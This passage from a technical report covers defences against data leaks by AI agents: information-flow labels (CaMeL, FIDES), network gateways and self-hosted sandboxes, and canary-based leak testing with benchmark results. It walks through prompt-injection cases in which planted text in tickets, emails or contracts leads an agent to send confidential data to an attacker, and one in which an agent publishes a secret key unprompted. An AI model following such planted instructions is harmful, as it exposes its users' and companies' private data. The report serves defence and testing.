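| Searching an index that the administrator manages | Medium risk | The same, though with fewer live requests to outside services |

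No action has a low risk rating. Among medium-risk actions, OpenAI considers reading from a trusted app safer than writing to one, because reading changes nothing an outsider could see.

Private data can leak even through a trusted app, such as a shared ticket system. Suppose a company's support staff use ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode, and the administrator has approved reading tickets and adding comments. Customers can open tickets and read the comments on their own tickets. An attacker opens a ticket containing instructions for ChatGPT. When an employee asks ChatGPT to post an update on each of the day's tickets, it follows those instructions and copies another customer's contract terms into its comment on the attacker's ticket. The attacker then signs in as usual and reads the terms.

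The data leaves through an approved site, as in the earlier support-ticket example, so an allowlist could not have prevented the leak. The administrator could have allowed only internal comments, which customers cannot see. This restriction would lower OpenAI's rating from high to medium if only trusted people could read those comments.

Even then, an employee might later give a contractor access to the ticket, or the system might email each comment to everyone following it. The administrator has to check who can see a comment now, who can change that, and where the system sends copies. OpenAI advises leaving a write action off unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. Staff could still ask ChatGPT to draft comments and then post the comments themselves.

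### Meta's Rule of Two

Lockdown Mode restricts a chat whether or not it contains anything private. A more selective rule allows outbound access until the agent needs private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, limits an agent in each session to at most two of Willison's three conditions for theft. Meta broadens two of the conditions, so that access to sensitive systems counts as well as access to private data, and changing something, such as deleting mail, counts as well as communicating outward. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to check them.

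Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that reads the web and holds its user's personal details. Its developer limits outward communication by having the user confirm each booking and by preventing the assistant from opening web addresses it constructed itself. A research assistant can browse freely if its browser contains none of the user's saved logins and it holds little other private data.

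An agent can also switch from one combination to another within a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose outbound access before it opens internal systems. Maria's assistant could read the latest rail news this way and then summarise her email. But it could not do the task she originally gave it, because it has to read her messages before it knows which facts to check. Many other useful tasks also require an agent to read a private document before it knows what to search for outside.

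Human approval allows such tasks, but Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without thinking and that approval doesn't suit an agent working in the background.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is more precise than a rule for the whole session because it labels each piece of data and checks the labels before the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of label. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted or an outsider could have written it.

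Anything the agent derives from labelled data inherits the restrictions of every source. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another. Only people on both lists may read a summary of the two files:

{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

If either file is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

A conventional program, not a language model, then checks the agent's tool calls against two rules. The first allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. The second allows a message only if every recipient has permission to read everything that went into it. Developers can apply either rule or both to a given tool.

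If a stranger emails Maria's assistant and tells it to send them a contract, both rules block the transfer, because the stranger's text influenced the decision and the stranger is not one of the contract's permitted readers. The main advantage over DLP is that rewording the contract makes no difference, since its label comes from its source.

A language model reads everything as one sequence, so once it has read an untrusted email, the checker has to treat all the model's later decisions as untrusted. The agent can then do very little. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, address this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

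### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. A planning model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program to fetch the email, find Bob's address and send the reminder.
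2. An interpreter, which is a conventional program, carries out these steps.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second model that has no tools. Planted text can mislead this model but cannot make it send anything.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, which an outsider may have written.
5. Before sending the reminder, it checks whether the address is one the user's policy trusts. If not, it can ask the user to approve the message.

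CaMeL added the tracking and the final check. In Willison's original design, planted text could make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The planning model would then send the message there, even though it had never read the planted text.

The division could also keep data from the provider. The second model does simpler work, so it could be a small model running on the user's own computer. The provider of the planning model would then receive the request but not the email.

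CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with attacks planted in the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that the benchmark counted two attacks as successful. In one, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a document specified. The other was counted by mistake, because the agent had only quoted a hotel review.

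Later tests confirmed CaMeL's security but found that it failed to complete many tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59, but some attacks on it succeeded. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each. CaMeL completed 32 to 34 of the 48 attempts with its policy checks off, depending on the model, and 18 with them on. With the checks on, no attack succeeded in any run that finished.

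Both teams compared CaMeL with their own systems, and *SecureClaw* ran it through an adapter, so CaMeL might do better if its developers ran it. A customer should still expect many tasks to fail. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, such as the list of trusted recipients. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden and the risk of warning fatigue.

### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides a piece of data from the planning model only if its label is stricter than those of the data the model has already read. The model might see an email's date but only a placeholder for its text. It can pass the placeholder to another tool, have an isolated model answer a question about the text, or open the text itself. If the model opens the text, FIDES treats its later decisions as untrusted.

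FIDES can also restrict the isolated model's answer to a fixed form. For example, to check whether an email contains a meeting request, the planner can require a yes or no. An attacker may be able to change that answer but cannot fit new instructions into it, so a policy may let the planner act on it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark test because few of the tasks needed it.

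In that test, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks. Another 21 succeeded against FIDES without the checks, because the planner could open untrusted text and act on it. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
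|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES therefore recovered many of the tasks that the checks alone would have blocked, but its completion rate in banking and Slack was still 46 percentage points below the unprotected agent's. It did worst in travel, where most tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaves. The checks hardly affected the ordinary agent there, but GPT-4o struggled with FIDES's placeholders. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

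A better model cannot recover every lost task. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to make a payment. The label checker cannot distinguish a genuine bill from an attacker's, since both are outside text that determines a payment, so someone has to vouch for the file before the agent can act on it.

The perfect security result also depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues knew which data fields the AgentDojo attacks used and marked them all as untrusted, but a customer doesn't know in advance where attackers will plant text. They used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, although others may also have received it. If a confidential file has a public label, the checker will let the agent send it out. FIDES also doesn't prevent an attacker from learning a little from the order of the agent's actions,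 a leak similar to the covert channels that Lampson described.

### Recovering the lost tasks

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons, which showed losses of up to 30 percent of tasks, were unfair to label checks. They compared protected agents working alone with unprotected agents that could act freely. In practice, many agents ask a person before doing anything consequential. With labels, an agent has to ask only when an action might break a rule, so the number of approvals is also worth measuring.

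The agent Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planning model the labels and rules, so that the model can search for a permitted way to do the task. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES without human help and cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a whole document. If an email contains ten jobs, Maria can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. But if an attacker has hidden an eleventh job in the email and she misses it, the agent will treat it as trusted too.

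Garby and colleagues found that secrets could escape CaMeL's tracking in some programs, so they designed a small programming language for agents and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its tracking has no such gaps. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of the 48 banking attempts, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks occurred in a task that required making a payment by following instructions in a file, and the agent's plan had marked that file as trustworthy. The proof does not rule out that mistake, and it assumes that the developer labels data sources correctly.

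Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL's separation of planning from untrusted text. One agent included untrusted text in its request to the next, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and sent job applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately.

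On the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The separate channels therefore added little protection against the benchmark's standard attacks, but they matter against an attacker who knows that several agents work together.

The extra token use varies widely between designs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the unprotected agent's token use. The FIDES version added 29.6 times, because it called the planning model again with the full history at every step.

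### Why a firewall cannot apply these rules alone

If an agent has read a confidential plan to buy a small company, searching a news site for that company's name could reveal the plan to whoever runs the site. The same search would be ordinary if the agent had read nothing private. A firewall receives an identical request in both cases, so to treat them differently it would need a record of what the agent had read, who was allowed to know it, and whether the user or a stranger had prompted the search. The request does not contain that record, but the software that runs the agent can keep one.

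*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes the same problem for any checker that handles only outgoing calls. Such a checker allows too much if it is designed to assume that the agent has read nothing sensitive, and blocks too much if it is designed to assume that the agent has read everything. The paper's system, FlowSeal, keeps a list of the private records the agent has read and gives it to the checker whenever the agent tries to write to or share with an outside destination. Comparing the outgoing text with those records helps the checker detect a paraphrase.

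Leaks of this kind can also happen without an attacker. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to start a software project by copying a settings file from another project, and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a secret key, which the agent publishes with everything else. The researchers observed this with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. Copying the file was harmless, and the user wanted the project published. A fixed network rule could have prevented the leak only by blocking GitHub altogether, and Adam and colleagues expect that users would quickly switch such a rule off.

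A firewall can still enforce a decision that other software makes. The agent's software could signal a proxy to close a session's outbound access as soon as the agent reads private data. The proxy would then also block direct connections from programs in the code runner. For server-side tools, the provider would have to build both parts. A customer that runs its own agent could build them itself, and Microsoft has published a tutorial with code for FIDES.

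## Sending the agent's traffic through the customer's own network

A company's firewall can filter or block an agent's requests only if they cross the company's network, and requests from server-side tools do not. The company can change this by running the tools in its own network, or by having the provider forward the agent's traffic to a gateway whose rules the company sets. Current products offer both, but usually for only some of the agent's tools.

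### How companies supervise other cloud software

Companies faced a similar problem when employees began keeping files and mail in cloud services. Many bought a cloud access security broker, software that monitors and controls how employees use such services. Some brokers act as a proxy between the employee and the service and can block an upload before it happens. Others use the service's programming interface to read its activity records and stored files, so they detect a transfer only afterwards. They may be able to withdraw a public link or quarantine a file, but by then someone may have copied the contents.

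Many companies also have a secure web gateway, a proxy that filters employees' general web traffic. Microsoft sells both products and explains how to run them side by side without sending the same traffic through two proxies (Microsoft, 2026).

Account restrictions are meant to stop employees from using personal accounts on an approved service. The company's proxy adds a list of permitted accounts to each sign-in request, and the service refuses sign-ins from any others. This works only on services that support it, and the proxy usually has to decrypt the traffic.

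A private network link connects the company to a cloud service without crossing the public internet. The company can then set the service to refuse all other connections. This setup controls who can reach the service but not where the service sends data. *Control 1.29*, a guide to network controls for Microsoft's Copilot Studio, therefore treats private links and outbound filtering as separate requirements.

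None of these measures would have stopped ShadowLeak, because the employee was using an approved account and the request to the attacker came from OpenAI's servers. A broker connected to the mailbox service might have reported that ChatGPT was reading mail, but the employee had asked it to do that.

### Running tools in the customer's cloud network

AWS operates the machines that run the browser and code runner in Amazon's AgentCore, but a customer can route the machines' traffic through its own private cloud network. In AWS's firewall design, a page request first passes through a gateway, which replaces the browser's private network address with a public one, and then reaches the firewall that checks the site name. The site's reply returns through the firewall only if the customer adds a separate routing rule.

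To inspect more than the site name, the customer can turn on TLS inspection and add rules that search the decrypted requests for personal data or credentials. The agent's browser must then trust the firewall's certificate. AWS's *Control where your AI agents can browse with Chrome enterprise policies* (2026) announced that AgentCore's browser accepts customers' own root certificates. The browser also accepts the policies that companies use to manage Chrome on employees' computers, such as one that stops it from saving passwords.

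The browser, the code runner and the runtime that hosts the agent each have their own network setting. In AWS's instructions, moving the code runner and the runtime into the customer's network is optional. If a customer follows only the required steps, the firewall will filter the browser's traffic but not the code runner's. Calls to the model pass through the customer's network only if the runtime is also in it.

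The customer can also remove the agent's internet access altogether. AWS's *Network connectivity patterns for agents deployed on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* (2026) describes four arrangements. In the strictest, there is no internet traffic in either direction, and the agent reaches Amazon's services through private connections.

AWS presents the firewall design as ready for production. Its main practical advantage is that a security team can reuse its existing rules, because the agent's traffic takes the same path as traffic from the company's other cloud software. However, AWS acknowledges that allowlists are harder to design for agents, which often need outside services.

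### Self-hosted sandboxes from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI use a different arrangement, in which they run the model and the harness, the program that passes the model's tool calls to the tools. The customer runs the sandbox where the agent executes code and opens files.

Suppose an agent built on Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, needs to download a price list from a supplier's website. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, a program called a worker runs in the customer's network and collects jobs from Anthropic over an outbound connection. Claude, running on Anthropic's servers, issues a command to download the file. The worker runs the command, so the request to the supplier leaves through the customer's firewall. The worker sends the result back to Anthropic so that Claude can continue.

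OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes almost the same path for the Agents API, OpenAI's service for developers building agents. The customer's firewall must allow connections to two OpenAI addresses, one for registering the sandbox and one for commands and results. Code the agent writes can read the key the sandbox uses to connect, but that key only allows connecting sandboxes.

The customer can inspect every request that programs in the sandbox make and log the commands and results that pass through the sandbox, but the results still go to the provider. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, which announced the feature, says that files and repositories don't leave the customer's perimeter, but this is true only of files the agent never opens. When the agent reads a contract, the text it reads goes to Anthropic as a tool result.

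Some tools run on the provider's servers even when the sandbox does not. Claude's web search and page-fetching tools run on Anthropic's servers, and one of OpenAI's code samples combines a self-hosted sandbox with OpenAI's web search and a remote tool server. With OpenAI, calls to tool servers start from OpenAI's servers by default, but customers can change a setting to start the calls from their own sandbox, where their firewall can filter the traffic.

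Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes are in public beta, and so is OpenAI's Agents API, according to Runloop, a company that hosts sandboxes. Customers who use Claude through Google Cloud can also host their own sandboxes but must write the worker themselves. Anthropic also lists Google's GKE Agent Sandbox as a place to run one. Both Google options apply to Claude, not to agents built on Google's Gemini models.

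A customer can run more than the sandbox. In OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, part of a toolkit for developers, the customer's application also runs the harness. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* lists an option to run the whole Managed Agents service on the customer's infrastructure, in which case the customer stores the session data.

### Tool servers behind a tunnel

A company that mainly wants to control access to an internal system can leave the agent on the provider's servers and host only the tool server. Anthropic offers a tunnel for this, similar to OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel.

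Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* describes how a call reaches a private system, such as a ticket database. A program in the company's network first opens an outbound connection to Cloudflare, which carries the traffic. Anthropic sends the encrypted call along that connection. A proxy in the company's network decrypts the call, checks that its destination is in a permitted range of internal addresses and passes the call to the tool server. The reply returns the same way.

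The company can inspect or refuse each call. Cloudflare cannot read the calls, but it can see the company's outbound network address, the timing and the amount of data. The proxy's log is also useful after an incident because, according to Anthropic, a request missing from the log never reached the company's network.

OpenAI's tunnel can also give an agent access to a few internal web services that have no tool server. The company chooses each destination and the permitted methods, and the agent cannot specify any other destination. The app events in ChatGPT's compliance records include use of the app but not individual tunnel requests, so the company should keep its own log at the tool server.

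With either tunnel, the agent can still forward a reply through the provider's other tools. Anthropic's tunnels are also a research preview, available on request with no commitment on uptime or support.

### Forwarding Copilot Studio traffic to a gateway

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, keeps the agents' tools on Microsoft's servers but lets the customer have the tools' traffic forwarded. An administrator turns on forwarding for an environment, which is a container for a group of agents and their data. Web requests from these agents then go first to Global Secure Access, a proxy service that many companies already use for employees' traffic. The service checks each request against the customer's policies and either sends it on or blocks it and logs the block.

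Microsoft's *Configure Global Secure Access, the Secure Web and AI Gateway for agents* lists three kinds of policy, for filtering web addresses, blocking known malicious sites, and controlling file uploads and downloads. Turning on forwarding does not apply any of these policies. Microsoft describes forwarding as a preliminary step that makes the traffic visible and controllable, and warns that without it these agents have unrestricted and unmonitored outbound access.

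Several limits matter to a customer that wants to prevent leaks:

- Bing searches by the agent do not go through the gateway.
- The gateway covers only certain connectors. The list includes Outlook, Slack and Google Drive but not SharePoint or Gmail.
- Custom connectors that existed before the administrator turned on forwarding bypass the gateway until someone updates them.
- The customer cannot add another company's DLP software.
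- One set of policies applies to the whole organisation, so an agent that handles payroll has the same permitted sites as one that answers questions about the canteen.

Microsoft also runs the gateway. The customer sets the rules and can read the logs, but a fault at Microsoft could affect both the agent and the gateway. The gateway is therefore less separate from the agent than a firewall in the customer's own network would be.

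Microsoft (2026) made Agent 365, its product for managing agents, generally available on 1 May. Collab365's *Microsoft adds network controls for Copilot Studio agents* reports that Agent 365 includes these network controls. Microsoft's setup instructions still label the gateway a preview unsuitable for production, but its introduction to the feature does not. A customer should confirm the gateway's status and support terms before relying on it.

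Microsoft's *Configure Global Secure Access MCP firewall to secure MCP traffic (preview)* (2026) describes another control, a firewall still in preview for traffic between agents and remote tool servers.

### Moving code and files but keeping web search

Suppose a company builds an agent on Claude Managed Agents to review supplier contracts. The agent opens the contracts from a file store, runs programs to compare prices and searches the web for news about each supplier. The company moves code execution and file access into its own network, where its firewall lets the sandbox contact only Anthropic and an internal store of software packages. The company keeps Anthropic's web search and page-fetching tools because building its own would take time.

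One supplier sends a contract containing a planted instruction for the agent to send a competitor's prices to an outside site. The firewall blocks the connection if the agent writes a program to do this, but not if it uses the page-fetching tool, because that request leaves from Anthropic's servers and never reaches the firewall. The table lists every route by which the agent can send data out.

| Exit | Where it leaves from | What the company can do |
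|---|---|---|
| A program contacts a website | The company's network | Block it at the firewall |
| The worker returns file text and command output to Anthropic | The company's network | Limit which files the agent can open |
| Claude fetches a web page | Anthropic's servers | Restrict the tool to listed sites, or remove it |
| Claude searches the web | Anthropic's servers | Restrict the sites searched, or remove the tool |
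| Claude calls an outside connector | Anthropic's servers | Remove the connector or its write actions |
| The agent saves notes to its memory store | The company's network, for storage at Anthropic | Make the store read-only, or leave it out |
| An employee's browser loads an image from the answer | The employee's device | Block it at the company's gateway, if the device uses it |

Page fetching is the most serious remaining exit because the request reaches whoever runs the site. A search query normally goes only to the provider and its search supplier, where an outside attacker cannot read it, but the query can still take confidential text outside the company's agreements. Microsoft, for example, warns that its Data Protection Addendum does not cover data that the web search tool in its Azure OpenAI service sends to Bing.

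Moving the sandbox may even have made it easier for data to leave through the web tools. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* explains that when Anthropic's own sandboxes use limited networking, one list of permitted hosts covers programs, web search and page fetching. An empty list blocks all three. A self-hosted sandbox does not limit the two web tools, so a company that had such a list before moving would lose that protection unless it set a separate list on each tool. The company should also ask whether Anthropic's exact-address rule for page fetching applies to this service.

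Anthropic's Cowork desktop app has a similar gap when companies run it with a model host they choose. Its allowlist covers page fetches and commands in the sandbox but, according to Anthropic, not web searches that the model's host carries out.

The easiest option is for the company to restrict the web tools to a few news sites and company registers. It could also use two agents, one to read contracts without web tools and one to search for supplier news without access to the contracts. An employee would give the second agent only the suppliers' names. This split fits Meta's Rule of Two and would suit the task well, since the news search doesn't depend on the contract's terms.

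The most thorough option is to replace the provider's tools with a search server in the company's network. Queries and page requests would then pass through the company's gateway, where the company could inspect them. For Cowork, Anthropic suggests pointing such a server at an index inside the company's network, so that no outside search supplier receives the queries. The model's host still sees each query, because the model generates it.

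### What the customer takes on

A customer that runs the sandbox in its own network also becomes responsible for securing it. According to Anthropic's *Security model*, the customer has to restrict the sandbox's outbound traffic, harden the software image, store and replace keys, and keep each user's work separate. Anthropic does not inspect the image and would not know that a key had leaked. Without outbound rules, the customer could be worse off than with the provider's restricted sandbox, because a misled agent could contact any site and might also reach internal systems. The sandbox therefore needs its own isolated part of the network.

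The rules also need regular work. AWS acknowledges that domain lists need constant manual updates and leave gaps. It also offers categories of sites that it maintains itself, which take less work but allow sites the customer has never reviewed. Customers must renew certificates for Anthropic's tunnels and check every older custom connector for Copilot Studio's gateway. Microsoft's *Configure Secure Web and AI Gateway for Copilot Studio agents (Preview)* rates both the effort of setting up that gateway and its effect on users as medium.

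Each tool call in a self-hosted sandbox makes a round trip between the provider and the customer. If this adds 0.2 seconds, an agent that makes 40 calls finishes eight seconds later, which few users would notice in a long task. Outages are a bigger concern. An Anthropic session waits in a queue if no worker is running, while requests through OpenAI's tunnel fail if its program in the customer's network is disconnected. The tunnel also limits each request to 120 seconds, including time in the queue, and by default accepts 600 requests a minute from one application.

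Self-hosting the sandbox removes some features. With Anthropic, for example, customers cannot attach files or GitHub repositories to a session in the usual way and have to supply them another way. Some limits on data handling also remain. OpenAI's Agents API stores data only in the United States and does not support zero data retention, wherever the sandbox runs. Anthropic's Managed Agents are not eligible for its agreement on US health data.

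The customer also gains access to material it may not want. Conversation content and tool results pass through the worker and remain in the customer's environment, where Anthropic's deletion rules no longer apply. Cowork can send a record of every search the model runs to the company's logging system. An employee who asks an agent about a medical condition or a dispute with a manager may not expect that the security team can read the question. Before turning on such logs, the company should decide who can open them, for what purpose and how soon it deletes them. Recording the destination and the decision, without the full text, is often enough for routine monitoring.

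A small company with no security team will struggle to do all this. It can rent a sandbox from a company such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. Cloudflare's version includes a proxy that can restrict which sites the agent reaches and add passwords to requests without showing them to the agent. But the small company still has to write the rules, and one more supplier handles its data.

Most small customers are safer using the provider's own sandbox with outbound access turned off or limited to a few sites, because they can set it up in minutes and have no servers to maintain. In some products, they have to change the setting themselves. For example, OpenAI's hosted sandboxes allow outbound access by default unless the customer's template restricts it.

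## Testing and monitoring the boundary

To find out whether an outbound control works, the customer has to examine the traffic, both in tests and in daily use. ShadowLeak and the flaw in Copilot's code runner showed that a normal-looking answer or the provider's documentation is not enough evidence.

### Setting up a leak test

A leak test needs a worthless secret, a server that the customer controls and some harmless runs for comparison.

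The secret is a canary, meaning fake data planted so that its appearance or use elsewhere reveals a leak. It could be an invented account number or a working key to an empty cloud account. The customer should put a different canary in each place the agent can read, so that a leaked value identifies where it came from. Each canary should look real, because a content filter may treat an obvious fake differently.

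The server stands in for the attacker's site and records every request that arrives. A test email or web page then tells the agent to send the canary there. The server's record is better evidence than the filter's log, which covers only requests that pass through the filter. Comparing the two gives four possible results:

| Filter's log | Test server | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No request | Nothing arrived | The agent didn't try, so the run did not test the filter |
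| Request refused | Nothing arrived | The filter stopped the leak |
| Request permitted | The canary arrived | The rules allow this leak |
| No request | The canary arrived | The data left by a route that the filter doesn't cover |

If the provider runs the filter, the customer may not be able to see its log. Without the log, an empty record on the test server could mean that the filter blocked the canary or that the canary failed to arrive for some other reason. To find out which, the customer can repeat the test in a test account with the filter off. If the canary arrives only when the filter is off, the filter probably stopped it.

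An employee can also test the filter without tricking the agent, by asking the agent to open an address on the test server. This test works even if the model reliably refuses planted instructions, but it could give a misleading result in ChatGPT, which appears to treat any address the user types as safe.

In the harmless runs, the agent does the same tasks without planted text. These runs show whether the agent would have made the suspicious requests anyway, and how much ordinary work the control blocks.

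### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay ran a test of this kind in February 2026 and described it in *Silent Egress* (2026). They built an agent on their own machines with a version of Qwen 2.5, an open model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. They put a secret in the text the model received. The user always asked the agent to summarise a web page, and the agent's software automatically gave the model the page's title, description and text. One server supplied pages with planted instructions and another recorded whatever the agent sent to the attacker.

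The researchers varied which of four parts of the page held the instructions, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it was told to send the secret in one request or several. They ran each of the 16 resulting configurations 30 times.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88 percent. In 95 percent of those runs, the answer gave no sign of it, so checking only the answers would have missed about 400 leaks. The attack succeeded about as often with redirects (213 of 240 runs) as with direct visits (210 of 240). Splitting the data across several requests made it harder to detect by inspecting each request separately, but also made the attack less reliable.

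The figure of 423 includes all requests that arrived, whether or not they contained the secret. When the agent was told to use one request, it contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs, and its first request contained sensitive data in 232. A customer should record both whether a request arrived and whether it contained the secret, because a request without the secret still shows that the route is open.

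In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server, which is good evidence that the planted text caused the leaks. Lan and colleagues also conclude that outbound traffic is a warning sign with very few false alarms, but the control runs don't support that conclusion for ordinary use. The researchers knew which server was the attacker's, and the harmless pages gave the agent no reason to contact it. A customer's agent contacts many legitimate sites, and the customer doesn't know in advance which addresses belong to attackers.

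The 88 percent figure is also a poor guide to current commercial agents. The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by placing the secret in front of the model and giving it only minimal instructions. They did not test commercial products, to avoid breaking the providers' terms of service. Customers should also check those terms before planting instructions in a live product. The researchers argue that stronger models might leak more because they follow instructions better and use tools more reliably. Newer results, such as those The Decoder reported for Claude Opus 5, suggest that at least some stronger models leak less.

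### Testing the defences

Lan and colleagues then tested defences on one of the 16 configurations, with 30 runs per defence. The table shows the paper's percentages converted to numbers of runs.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request arrived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Stricter system prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
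| Both of these | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, told the agent never to follow instructions from web content. This cut the leak rate from 100 percent to 67 percent (20 of 30 runs), but with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 49 to 81 percent. Adding the tags reduced the number of leaks from 20 to 17, a difference that could easily be chance.

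The allowlist gave the clearest result. The agent tried to send data in all 30 runs and the list stopped it every time, so the filter must have made the difference. However, the researchers chose an attacker's site that was plainly off the list, so the test showed that the software enforced its list, but not that the list was well chosen. The test did not cover leaks through a permitted site, such as those that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

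The attacks also did not adapt to the defences. The filter for suspicious addresses blocks those that contain certain words, and the paper's example attack address contains one of them. A real attacker can change the address after a failure. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might get past these checks.

Attempts fell from 30 to 7 (23 percent of runs) with the word filter and to none with the filter for random-looking text. These results are hard to explain because both content filters were outside the model and examined a request only after the agent had made it, so neither should have changed how often the agent tried.

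Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the secret in the word-filter test. But a rewritten secret that passed the filter should have reached the attacker's server, which recorded nothing. They also suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the other filter was active, but the paper doesn't describe any way the model could have known about that filter.

The example key in the paper adds to the doubt. Its Shannon entropy is only about 3.85, and the filter for random-looking text blocks values with an entropy above 4.0, so the filter would have let the key through if the test used it. Unlike most real keys, the example key also contains words that the word filter searches for.

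The paper does not establish why the attempts fell. The cause could be how the software counted them or some other difference between the runs. The content filters' two zeros are therefore weak evidence for DLP. The word filter stopped seven requests, and the other filter had nothing to stop. The test of all the defences together has the same problem, because the agent made no attempts.

None of these tests measured how much the defences would interfere with a user's normal tasks. The agent already had the page and needed no further requests to summarise it, so a filter that blocked all traffic would have scored just as well as the allowlist. A customer should run the agent's normal tasks with each control on and count how many it can still finish.

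### How much zero leaks in 30 runs can prove

Suppose a defence fails at a fixed rate *p*, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no leaks in 30 runs is then

(1 − *p*)³⁰

A control that leaks data in 5 percent of attempts would pass the test about 21 percent of the time.

To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

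*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If 30 runs produce no leaks, the true leak rate could still be nearly 10 percent. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of that figure.

| Runs without a leak | Highest plausible leak rate at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

By the same calculation, the 120 harmless runs are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5 percent, even for the attacker's server.

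These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Repeated runs are most useful for a defence that relies on the model, such as a system prompt, because the model may behave differently each time. An allowlist should treat the same request the same way every time, so sending it 30 times is little better than sending it once. An allowlist is more likely to fail on a route that nobody tested.

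For a fixed filter, the customer should therefore vary its tests. It can start with one test for each kind of request in its inventory, including requests from the browser, programs in the code runner, connectors and images in the answer. It can also test redirects, name lookups and direct connections to a numeric address. Some tests should continue for several minutes after the conversation ends, to catch delayed leaks like the one through Copilot's generated files. The customer should repeat the tests whenever the provider changes a tool.

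### What providers' records contain

Between tests, a customer depends partly on the provider's activity records, which usually cover what the agent read better than where it sent data.

Microsoft automatically creates audit records for Copilot if the customer has auditing on. Each record identifies the user, the time and the app, and lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot opened to answer the request. For each item, it can include the sensitivity label, whether a policy blocked access and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection. The record would help an investigator find a planted email only if Microsoft's detector had recognised the attack or the investigator already had a reason to look.

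The records list an ID for each prompt and answer but leave out the text, so an investigator has to find the messages elsewhere. None of the common fields Microsoft describes is specifically for the destination of an outgoing web request. A customer could run a leak test and check whether the test server's address appears anywhere in the records.

Microsoft charges extra for records for other companies' AI products. An administrator first has to turn on pay-as-you-go billing, and Microsoft then keeps these records for 180 days.

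OpenAI offers activity records for ChatGPT to Enterprise and Edu customers. According to Elastic, which makes software for collecting and searching logs, the records cover conversations, requests to connected apps and the apps' responses, Codex's tool calls, and connector calls by agents that a customer has set up in its workspace. Lockdown Mode does not change which records are available, so turning it on gives a personal account no additional records.

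In December 2025 OpenAI announced log files with "minutes-level latency". In many cases that is soon enough to cancel a stolen password, but it is too late to stop the request that sent it out.

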